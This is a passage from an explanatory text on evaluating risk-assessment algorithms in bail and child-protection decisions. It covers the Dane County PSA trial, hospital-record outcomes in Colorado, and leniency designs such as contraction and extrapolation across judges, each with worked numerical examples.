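The randomisation mattered because a lot else was changing in the county at the time. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report to the county, lists a shorter wait between arrest and hearing, less drug testing, more text-message reminders of court dates, and more citations in place of arrests. A comparison of the years before and after the PSA would have mixed its effect with those of the other reforms. In the trial, these reforms applied equally to odd and even cases.

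### Why the unknown total cancels out

Because of selective labels, the trial can't show how many mistakes the judge made in total, but Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that it can measure the change in both kinds of error.

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and the judge either releases or detains each person. Without the tool, the judge releases 600 people, and 120 of them reoffend. With the tool, the judge releases 620, and 118 reoffend. Releasing someone who reoffends is a wrongly lenient decision, so the share of such decisions falls by 0.2 percentage points, from 12.0 to 11.8 per cent. The court's records are enough for this half of the calculation.

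Wrongly harsh decisions are hidden among the 400 people detained in one group and the 380 detained in the other. However, the judge either releases or detains every defendant who would not reoffend, so

wrongly harsh decisions = all defendants who would not reoffend − those of them whom the judge released.

Let H be the unknown number of people in each group who would not reoffend if released. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, H should be the same in both, apart from random variation. Without the tool, the judge released 480 people who did not reoffend, so H − 480 decisions were wrongly harsh. With the tool, the judge released 502 such people, so H − 502 decisions were wrongly harsh. H cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which shows that the tool prevented 22 wrongly harsh decisions, a reduction of 2.2 percentage points.

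The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest values of H that fit the data, and for one in between.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended (wrongly lenient) | 120 | 118 | −2 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 480 | 502 | +22 |
| Wrongly harsh if H = 502 | 22 | 0 | −22 |
| Wrongly harsh if H = 700 | 220 | 198 | −22 |
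| Wrongly harsh if H = 880 | 400 | 378 | −22 |

An evaluator doesn't need to know H. Each case scores 1 if the judge released someone who reoffended, −ℓ if the judge released someone who did not, and 0 if the judge detained the person, where ℓ is the loss ratio. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the change in average loss. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad (ℓ = 1), the averages here are −0.360 without the tool and −0.384 with it, so the tool reduced mistakes by 2.4 per 100 cases.

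The trial can't show how large that improvement is relative to the judge's total mistakes. Without the tool, the judge made somewhere between 142 and 520 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so removing 24 of them would be a reduction of between 5 and 17 per cent.

### What can go wrong with the calculation

H is equal in the two groups only on average. One group may by chance contain more harmless people than the other, and in a trial of this size chance can strongly affect the result. In the example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 fewer mistakes per 100 cases to about 4 more. A trial would need roughly 13,000 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 2.4 percentage points.

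The calculation also assumes that the tool affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and some of them changed their behaviour. Supervision is a more serious threat in Dane County. The framework made recommendations about both bail and how closely to supervise people after release, but Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at whether the judge demanded cash. Suppose that the tool led the judge to order closer supervision for some of the 620 people released, and that this stopped ten of them from reoffending. Without the extra supervision, 128 would have reoffended and 492 would not. The judge's choices about whom to release would then have raised the rate of wrongly lenient decisions by 0.8 points and lowered the rate of wrongly harsh ones by 1.2 points, a net gain of 0.4 points instead of 2.4. The rest of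 the gain would be a real benefit of supervision, but we would wrongly attribute it to better judgement about whom to release.

The other assumption is that the tool's use in one case does not affect decisions in another. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout. After several months of reading printouts, a judge might notice that earlier missed court dates count heavily towards the score, and start giving them more weight in every case. The cases without the printout would then no longer show how the judge decides without the tool, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced one form of this risk by using only each person's first arrest in the study, so that a judge's memory of someone's earlier score could not affect the decisions they analysed. Imai and colleagues tested whether the assignment of earlier cases influenced later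 decisions and found no sign that it did, though a gradual change in the judge's habits would be harder to detect.

### What the printout changed

In 2025 Ben-Michael and colleagues published their analysis of the trial in *PNAS*. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. They treated a signature bond as the lenient decision and any cash bail as the harsh one. They found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the printout, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

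Imai and colleagues had already published the counts behind this comparison, in a slightly earlier version of the data.

| | Without the printout | With the printout | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail, new arrest | 53 (5.6%) | 57 (6.0%) | +0.4 |
| Cash bail, no new arrest | 185 (19.6%) | 186 (19.6%) | 0.0 |
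| All cases | 943 | 948 | |

Wrongly lenient decisions fell by 1.1 percentage points. The share of people who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble rose by 0.7 points, so wrongly harsh decisions fell by the same amount. In total, there were 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 fewer to 5.5 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for age, record and other characteristics, which should narrow this range somewhat, and they call their estimates relatively precise. Even so, "no significant gain" here means that the data are compatible with both a useful improvement and appreciable harm. On these raw counts, the tool would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

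The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, but not to quite the same kinds of people. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without the printout and 76 per cent with it. If the printout only moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about six decisions in every 100. Those changes would remove at most six mistakes, and that many only if the judge was wrong and the PSA right every time. If the PSA was right in 60 per cent of the changed decisions, there would be about one fewer mistake per 100 cases. Even a trial several times larger would probably not detect that difference.

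Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied less when the judge had the printout, and this effect was strong and statistically significant. Treating similar defendants similarly may be valuable in itself, but it does not show that the decisions became more accurate, because a judge could be uniformly too harsh.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the types of case in which seeing the PSA would help the judge. Their best rule was to provide it only when the scores for missing court and committing a new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never providing it.

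### What if the court had followed the score automatically?

The trial had no group in which the AI alone decided cases. But court staff calculated the PSA for every defendant, so researchers can still put bounds on how well the AI would have done alone.

The judge had no printout in 943 cases, and agreed with the PSA in 659 of them. In 195 cases, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, so the defendants' later behaviour is on record. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash where the PSA recommended a signature bond, and how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown.

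The published counts don't show how many of the 195 had a new arrest, so suppose that 78 (40 per cent) did and 117 did not. Following the PSA would then have avoided 78 wrongly lenient decisions and added 117 wrongly harsh ones. In the best case for the PSA, none of the 89 people in the other group would have had a new arrest, so following it would also have avoided 89 wrongly harsh decisions. That would still have left 28 more wrongly harsh decisions than the judge made. In the worst case, all 89 would have had a new arrest, and following the PSA would have led to 11 more wrongly lenient decisions and 117 more wrongly harsh ones.

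Which system is better then depends on the loss ratio ℓ. Even in its best case, the PSA does worse than the judge if 28ℓ is greater than 78, that is, if ℓ is above about 2.8. The PSA is not certain to do better at any value of ℓ, because in its worst case it makes more mistakes of both kinds than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, using both groups of the trial to narrow the bounds. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed one in 85 per cent of cases without the printout and 89 per cent with it. Randomisation should make the people in the two groups alike, so researchers can use whichever group leaves fewer outcomes unknown. If both mistakes are equally bad, this alone narrows the bounds from about 19 percentage points wide to 15 or less.

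Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more wrongly harsh decisions than the judge did, while the difference in wrongly lenient decisions was generally not significant. The judge alone is preferable to the PSA alone if ℓ is 1.78 or more. Below 1.78 the data don't settle which is better, and the PSA was not preferable at any value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100. They conclude that PSA-alone decisions are less accurate than the judge's, which is a little too strong for new crimes, because at ℓ = 1 the PSA's total error rate could be higher or lower than the judge's.

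The threshold depends on which outcome bail is meant to prevent. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues give 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. Only about 5 per cent of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, so if violence is the only concern, most cash bail is unnecessary. By that standard, the PSA will look very harsh, because it recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, unless unnecessary bail hardly matters.

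The same method can test any other way of making the decision if researchers can work out what that approach would recommend in each past case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an openly available large language model, by giving it the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asking whether to impose cash bail. Llama 3 was also considerably harsher than the judge in every subgroup. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and had none of the police affidavits or lawyers' arguments that the judge had. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could run a newer model on the same 1,891 cases without involving new defendants.

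### The final report

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran the trial, reported to the county on the full trial in January 2024. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Their clearest example is people who scored 5 for new crime, the second-highest score.

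| Score of 5 for new crime | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the printout | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Without the printout | 58% | 19% | 23% |

The differences for signature bonds and low cash bail were statistically significant. But 28 per cent of defendants had a new arrest when the judge saw the printout and 27 per cent when the judge did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or several measures of racial fairness. They concluded that the PSA had brought none of the improvements the county hoped for and had done no harm.

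They offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not distinguish high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. The other is that bail itself did little to change behaviour. By their estimate, the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, who would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail.

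### Was the score weak, or was bail?

Defendants with high scores for missed court were only modestly more likely to miss court than those with low scores. This is the evidence that the score was weak, but it is also consistent with a decent score and a judge who used other information well. The comparison includes only people who spent at least one day out of jail before trial. If the judge kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those who got out would be less likely to miss court than high scorers in general, and the score would seem weaker than it was. Closer supervision of high scorers would have the same effect.

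The arithmetic better supports the explanation that bail was ineffective. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, showing judges the printout moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5 per cent of people respond to bail, that prevents fewer than one new offence per 100 defendants in this group. In the rest of the trial, low scorers were more likely to get signature bonds when the judge saw the printout, which would push arrests slightly in the other direction. With 3,000 cases in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference in new arrests of about three percentage points or more, so it would almost certainly have missed any effect on crime, however good the score was.

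The 5 per cent figure deserves some caution, though, because nobody observes the same person under both decisions and the researchers needed further assumptions to estimate it. The interim counts also suggest that large amounts of bail do make a difference. New arrests followed 29 per cent of signature bonds and 30 per cent of cash bail orders of up to $1,000, but only 14 per cent of larger ones. The judge presumably set high bail for people who seemed riskier, so they were probably not safer to begin with. More likely, many of them could not pay and stayed in jail. Large amounts of bail may have prevented crime by keeping some people locked up, while small sums had little effect.

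If cash bail does little to reduce crime, that could explain why new arrests did not fall, but it can't explain why the judge's error rate did not improve in the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Their definition of a mistake depends only on how each person would behave on a signature bond, so the judge could have made fewer mistakes even if cash bail had no effect. The lack of improvement must have some other cause. The score may have been poor, the judge may already have known most of what it contained, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit from changing about six decisions in 100. The published results are not enough to separate these possibilities.

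### Counting what bail prevents

The same point bears on a known weakness of the error table, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if bail would not prevent the offence. This could be common in Dane County. If 28 per cent of defendants would offend on a signature bond, and cash bail would change the behaviour of only 5 per cent of all defendants, then bail would prevent nothing in roughly four out of five of those "correct" cases.

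Imai and colleagues tried to avoid this by grouping defendants according to how they would behave under each bail decision. To do so, they had to assume that the judge's decisions did not depend on unrecorded information that also predicted behaviour, which is doubtful because the judge had affidavits and lawyers' statements that the researchers never saw. They tested how far their results depended on that assumption. They also found tentative evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

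In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) give a condition under which a loss that depends on both potential outcomes can be measured. The condition is that the loss is additive, which roughly means that it breaks down into separate parts that each depend on only one potential outcome. They also prove that with two possible outcomes, every such loss is additive under a monotonicity restriction. Here, that restriction would mean that cash bail never causes anyone to offend who would not have done so on a signature bond.

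The Dane County counts show how this works. Under the restriction, there are three kinds of people: those who would not offend under either decision, those who would offend only on a signature bond, and those who would offend either way. The judge can then make three mistakes, and the trial reveals the change in each:

- Demanding cash from someone who would not offend either way. This is the wrongly harsh decision from before, which fell by 0.7 points.
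- Demanding cash from someone who would offend either way, so that bail achieves nothing. Anyone who offends after a cash bail order belongs to this group, because under the restriction they would have offended on a signature bond too. These cases are on record, and they rose by 0.4 points.
- Giving a signature bond to someone whom cash bail would have stopped. The people who would offend either way make up the same share of both groups, so any difference in the total rate of new arrests must come from this mistake. The rate fell from 28.0 to 27.3 per cent, or by 0.7 points.

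These changes are as small as the others, and all are within the range of chance. The result is still null after accounting for what bail prevents, so it shows neither that the PSA succeeded nor that it failed. The restriction itself could be wrong, since people may lose their jobs or homes after a few weeks in jail and become more likely to offend.

Koch and Imai also prove that when there are only two possible decisions, any additive loss of this kind ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss that depends only on the decision taken and what happened afterwards. The scoring rule of 1, −ℓ and 0 is an example. An institution that cares about what its decisions prevent can therefore still use observed results to compare two ways of deciding, if it accepts the conditions. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a companion paper, shows that preferences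 about outcomes that never happened can be coherent, for example in never ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

### A child-protection trial with outcomes from hospital records

Evaluators don't need to count wrong decisions if they can measure the harm that the decisions are meant to prevent. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) did this in a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have a few minutes per family and investigate about 30 per cent of reports. They could consult a score for a random half of families, which predicted, on a scale from 1 to 20, the chance that the agency would take the child into foster care within two years. The score mostly summarised the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could have looked up themselves. The teams recorded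 the score in at least 73 per cent of the discussions where it was available.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family kept its original group if it was reported again. They contrast this with another child-protection trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which randomised by day and team. In that trial, a family could switch groups when it was reported again, so families reported more often were more likely to be assessed with the score at least once.

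To measure harm, they linked the children to statewide hospital records. They built a harm index from six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, emergency admissions and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for families whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21 per cent lower, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index was about 60 per cent lower.

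Hospital records have two advantages over the outcomes in Dane County. A hospital records a child's broken arm whether or not anyone investigated the family, whereas a defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again. Hospital staff also have no part in the agency's decisions, so their records are less likely to reflect its habits. Grimon and Mills also looked at repeat reports to the agency, the outcome it could most easily have measured itself. These fell by only 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Repeat reports from the police, which are relatively reliable, were 12.5 per cent lower, and those from teachers and other education staff were 7.6 per cent higher, but neither difference was significant. An evaluation based on repeat reports alone would probably have concluded that the score had no effect.

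Outside records have problems too. An investigation may itself lead to a medical check, so the researchers ignored the first 30 days after each family entered the trial. Families might also become more reluctant to take a child to hospital, but the score did not significantly change the total number of visits. The tool was temporarily unavailable in 11 per cent of the cases meant to have access to the score, and those children did no better than the comparison group. This suggests that the benefit came from seeing the score.

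The improvement seems to have come from better choices about whom to investigate, because the number of investigations did not change. Grimon and Mills tested this with reasoning similar to the Dane County calculation. Randomisation gave both groups the same potential for harm at the outset. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score, so they had presumably left out fewer children in danger. Among those they did investigate, the share with injuries was five percentage points higher with the score, from a base of 6 per cent. Yet the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and instead discussed what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better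 than the score would have done alone, but they had to infer this because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided.

This is better evidence of improved decisions than anything from Dane County, but it is not overwhelming. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and none of the six fell significantly by itself at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimated fall in injuries has also changed, from the 29 per cent that Grimon and Mills reported in January 2025 to 21 per cent in the later version, which leaves out 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. That exclusion is sensible, since those meetings could not have benefited from the score, but it shows how much the estimate depends on such choices. The harm index also leaves out the distress that an unnecessary investigation causes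 a family.

Several differences between the two trials may explain their results. Hundreds of workers took part in Colorado, whereas Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County analysis evaluated a single judge. The Colorado score saved a hurried team from searching messy records. An investigation can also protect a child, whereas small amounts of bail seem to have changed very little. Prediction quality is a less convincing explanation, because the Colorado tool's AUC of 0.76 was only slightly above the 0.64 to 0.73 that reviewers have found for pretrial scores.

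A newer trial, reported in Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), also found benefits. It randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a risk score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The placements show that the score changed decisions, but not that the decisions were right, because placement is one of those decisions. The fall in reports is stronger evidence of benefit, but the Colorado trial suggests that such reports are a noisy measure of harm, and the adults around a child in foster care may be more or less likely to report a concern than those around the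 child before.

The Access to Justice Lab is running trials of the PSA in other places and plans to check whether its two explanations hold there too. Those trials will help show whether the Dane County result depended on one judge in one court. Asylum authorities would find it harder to copy the Colorado design, because the people they send away are beyond the reach of the hospitals and courts whose records could show what happened to them.

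## Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Few institutions have run trials like those in Dane County and Colorado, but many assign cases almost at random. Bail courts often schedule judges by rota, so whether a defendant meets a lenient judge or a strict one is largely luck. A leniency design uses that luck as a substitute for an experiment. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide for researchers, gives patent examiners, child-protection investigators and loan officers as further examples of officials whose differences in leniency can be used this way.

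Suppose that judges A and B work the same rota and each sees 1,000 defendants. Judge A releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend, and judge B releases 800, of whom 140 reoffend. Their defendants should be alike apart from chance differences, so the 40 extra reoffenders come from judge A's 100 extra releases. If judge B detained everyone judge A would have detained plus 100 others, researchers can estimate that about 40 per cent of those 100 would have reoffended if released, although nobody observed what they would have done.

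### How contraction works

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the same pair of judges to test an algorithm. It starts with the 900 defendants judge A released, whose later behaviour is all on record. The algorithm, trained on other cases, ranks the 900 by risk and removes the 100 riskiest. That leaves 800 people, the same number that judge B released. Suppose that 60 of the 100 removed had reoffended, and 120 of the remaining 800.

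| Per 1,000 defendants | Released | Reoffended | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Judge B | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |
| Judge A's releases without the 100 riskiest | 800 | 120 | 15% |

The algorithm chooses additional people to detain only from those whom judge A released, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how they would have behaved. Judge B and the algorithm both end up with 200 people in jail, so each extra reoffender the algorithm detains replaces someone who would not have reoffended. The algorithm makes 20 fewer wrongly lenient decisions than judge B and 20 fewer wrongly harsh ones, so it performs better at any loss ratio and the evaluator doesn't need to choose one.

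The same data can show how many people the algorithm could keep out of jail. If 40 of the 60 riskiest people on its list reoffended, removing only those 60 would reduce the number of reoffenders to judge B's 140. The court would then release 840 people instead of 800, with no more reoffenders.

Contraction can only make judge A stricter. To test a release rate of 95 per cent, the algorithm would have to release 50 of the 100 people judge A detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The method therefore cannot test a release rate higher than that of the most lenient judge.

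The result is also partly due to judge A, who had already detained 100 people before the algorithm made its choices. An algorithm working alone would rank all 1,000 defendants and release the 800 with the lowest scores. Suppose those 800 include 40 people whom judge A detained, and that 108 of the other 760 reoffended. The algorithm alone would then release between 108 and 148 people who reoffend, depending on how many of the 40 would do so. It would probably do better than judge B, who released 140 people who reoffended, but this can't be confirmed from the records.

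### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge on the rota released every defendant, the reoffending rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for defendants in general. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) starts from this imaginary "supremely lenient" judge. Courts seldom have such a judge, so the paper measures how reoffending changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extends the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent.

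Suppose judge C, on the same rota, releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them (15 per cent) reoffend. The reoffending rates for the three judges are then 15, 17.5 and 20 per cent at release rates of 70, 80 and 90 per cent. A straight line through them reaches 22.5 per cent at full release. On that estimate, 225 of every 1,000 defendants would reoffend if all were released, so 45 of the 100 people judge A detained would have reoffended.

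The evaluator can score the algorithm in the same way. Among the people whom each judge released, the evaluator counts those who reoffended and whom the algorithm would also have released. If these make up 11, 11.5 and 12 per cent of the three judges' releases, the line reaches 12.5 per cent at full release. The algorithm alone would therefore release 125 reoffenders per 1,000 defendants. This gives a complete count of mistakes for everyone:

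| Per 1,000 defendants | Wrongly lenient | Wrongly harsh | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (900 released) | 180 | 55 | 235 |
| Judge B (800 released) | 140 | 115 | 255 |
| Judge C (700 released) | 105 | 180 | 285 |
| Algorithm alone (800 released) | 125 | 100 | 225 |

This is a real advance on the Dane County trial, which could measure only the change in mistakes, but the extra information comes from assuming a straight line. Without that assumption, the records show only that between 180 and 280 of the 1,000 defendants would reoffend. The straight line implies that risk rises gently from group to group, from 35 per cent of the people whom judge B released and judge C did not, to 40 per cent of judge A's extra releases, to 45 per cent of the people nobody released. The last group could be much more dangerous, because even a lenient judge will detain a man who has just tried to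 flee the country. If 80 of the last 100 would reoffend, judge A made 20 wrongly harsh decisions, not the 55 implied by the line.

Arnold and colleagues compare the extrapolation to a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers estimate what happens at a threshold from cases close to it. The comparison is fair if some judges release nearly everyone, but weaker if even the most lenient judge releases far fewer. Researchers can fit curves instead of straight lines, but a curve also needs data near full release to be reliable.

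When Arnold and colleagues applied the method to New York City, they found errors that the records of released defendants could not have revealed. At the city's average release rate of 73 per cent, a machine-learning algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest), even though race was not an input. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later used differences between judges to build algorithms that did not have this disparity and predicted misconduct more accurately.

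### What the studies of real judges found

The best-known results come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York bail records. In their simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to release would cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, because New York judges were supposed to consider only that risk.

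These headline figures don't come from contraction alone, because the simulated algorithm also releases some people whom the judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues used released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. This brings back the look-alike problem, since judges may have detained them for good reasons that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much worse than similar released defendants the detained people would have to behave to undo the gains. This test makes their result more credible, but the result is still an estimate.

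In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) objected that comparing an algorithm with all the judges pooled together assumes that the judges have the same priorities and equally good private information. Rambachan instead tested each judge separately, looking for decisions that neither consistent priorities nor private information could explain.

To illustrate the test, suppose that the most lenient judges release 95 of every 100 people in a low-risk group, and 5 of those 95 miss court. Even if the 5 detained people would all have missed court, at most 10 in 100 would do so if everyone were released. Another judge releases 80 of 100 such people, and 4 of them miss court. At most 6 of the 20 people she detained, or 30 per cent, would therefore have missed court. If she also releases a high-risk group in which 45 per cent miss court, she has made a mistake.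 A judge who detains everyone above some level of risk should detain a riskier group than she releases, wherever she sets the level and whatever she notices in the courtroom.

Rambachan applied this to the 25 busiest judges in New York, who had each decided at least 5,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. At least five of them (20 per cent) made systematic mistakes of this kind. The true number may be higher, because the test misses mistakes when the bounds are too wide. The result also depends on which characteristics are assumed to affect a judge's priorities. The minimum share was 20 per cent when Rambachan assumed that priorities could vary with race and age, and 32 per cent when they could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. If priorities could vary with every characteristic, no pattern of decisions would count as a mistake. Because of omitted payoffs, a judge can also fail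 the test without having predicted badly.

The mistakes were concentrated among the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, and the judges reacted too little to the difference between them. Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the two extremes never made the result worse, even on the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes, and improved it by up to 20 per cent. Letting it decide all their cases made the result worse for some loss ratios, by up to 25 per cent. For loss ratios between 0.3 and 0.8, full automation either failed to improve this worst-case result or made it worse. The judges' private information may have been useful for defendants in the middle of the risk range, where the records are least informative.

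Both New York studies compare judges with algorithms the judges never saw. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already received a recommendation and often overrode it. They compared the decisions judges made with the recommendation to those the algorithm would have made alone, holding each judge's release rate fixed. For each of many cutoffs, they took the defendants who scored below it and estimated their misconduct rate by extrapolating across judges. This gave them the misconduct the algorithm would have produced at every release rate the judges had chosen.

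Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15 per cent increase. Around 90 per cent of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random choices. Six judges, about 10 per cent, beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, these six put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

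Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, which addresses much of the concern about the line used to extrapolate. The results do not show whether the algorithm's recommendations helped, because every judge in the study had them. A judge who makes poor overrides may still decide better with the algorithm than without it.

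### Why the simulated gains were larger than the trial's

The Dane County trial found no significant gain from giving a judge the score, and its small size is not enough to explain the contrast with New York. Without the score, 22.4 per cent of defendants received a signature bond and had a new arrest. The 24.7 per cent cut simulated for New York would have lowered that share by 5.5 percentage points. The judge gave the same number of signature bonds in both groups, as in the New York simulation, and the share fell by 1.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 4.8 to a rise of 2.6. The trial therefore narrowly rules out a gain as large as the simulated one, at least for new arrests.

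The simulation assumed that the court would follow the algorithm in every case, but the printout changed only about six decisions in 100. Even if every change had prevented a mistake, the effect could hardly have matched the simulation. The evidence on whether algorithms predict better than unaided judges is also mixed, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

Reluctance to follow the tool does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the bounds from Dane County suggest that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. Two differences between the tools probably matter. First, the New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the PSA is a nine-item national formula. Second, the New York simulation gave the algorithm the judges' own release rate, so it could improve on their decisions only by choosing different people to release. The PSA came with a fixed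 rule that recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, when the judge was imposing it on about a quarter. A tool can rank people well and still give poor recommendations if its cutoff is too strict for the loss ratio that the court would choose.

Some of the simulated gain may also be an artefact of the look-alike assumption. It is hard to say how much, because no court has tested the New York algorithm in a randomised trial.

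### Do lenient and strict judges see similar people?

All of these methods fail if the lenient judges get the easier cases. A judge who always sits on Saturday nights will see different defendants from one who sits on Tuesday mornings, and some of the difference in their release rates will come from the defendants. Researchers usually compare only judges who could have received the same case. In New York, a rotation calendar assigns judges to shifts, and lawyers have little say over which judge hears a case, so Rambachan compared cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year.

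Researchers can partly check whether cases are assigned as good as randomly. If they are, a judge's leniency should not predict her defendants' age, charge or record. In Rambachan's data, leniency did not predict these overall, but the check failed for young Black defendants. One failure among several subgroups could be chance. The check can't detect unrecorded differences, so confidence about those has to come from knowing how the court assigns cases. An asylum office that gives difficult claims to its most experienced officials could use the method only within a group of officials who receive claims at random.

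Even perfect randomisation does not prevent bias when each official has decided only a few cases. If someone has decided ten claims, granting one more of them raises her grant rate by ten percentage points. Officials who happened to receive strong claims will look lenient, so measured leniency will partly reflect the strength of the claims, which is the bias that the design was meant to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend estimating each official's leniency from all cases except the one under study, using a method that also accounts for differences between offices and periods. The Home Office would face this problem in practice, because its decision-makers typically leave after about 11 months.

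### Do judges differ only in whom they release?

A leniency design relies on what economists call exclusion, the assumption that the judge's identity affects defendants only through the release decision. But judges also order supervision, set bail at amounts that people can or can't pay, refer defendants for treatment, and explain the next court date clearly or badly.

Suppose judge B's supervision orders stopped 30 of the people she released from reoffending, so that 140 reoffended instead of 170. Contraction would compare the algorithm's 120 with the 140 and understate how much better the algorithm was at choosing whom to release. If judge A had ordered the supervision instead, it would have reduced reoffending in the group the algorithm chose from, making the algorithm look better than it was.

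In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the algorithm were also much more likely to impose conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. Angelova and colleagues attribute these judges' success to better use of private information, with support from the survey and other evidence. But if treatment helps people stay out of trouble, some of these judges may have been better at helping defendants than at predicting what they would do. An institution could test this by comparing defendants who received the same conditions, but judges choose conditions for a reason, so the comparison would no longer be random.

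Part of the problem is that the analysis reduces many possible orders to "release" or "detain". Rambachan repeated the New York analysis with bail amounts and defendants' ability to pay them, and found that at least 32 per cent of the judges made decisions that their predictions could not justify. This suggests that the mistakes found in the simpler analysis did not result from leaving out bail, but the new analysis does not cover supervision or treatment.

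### Would a strict judge detain everyone a lenient one does?

The calculation that 40 per cent of judge A's extra releases would reoffend assumed that judge B detained everyone whom judge A detained. This assumption, called monotonicity, means that a judge who is stricter than another overall is at least as strict in every case. In effect, the judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for detention.

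It is hard to believe that a stricter judge detains everyone a more lenient judge would detain. One judge may be severe about drugs and relaxed about fraud, and another the reverse. Judges also differ in skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on radiologists in which differences in skill explained about 40 per cent of the variation in how readily they made a diagnosis. If the assumption is wrong, judge B may have released 50 people whom judge A detained and detained 150 whom judge A released, and the 40 extra reoffenders would be the net result of both differences. Contraction would still correctly compare two sets of decisions, but we could no longer say that the algorithm and judge B had started from the same 900 people and chosen a different 100 to remove.

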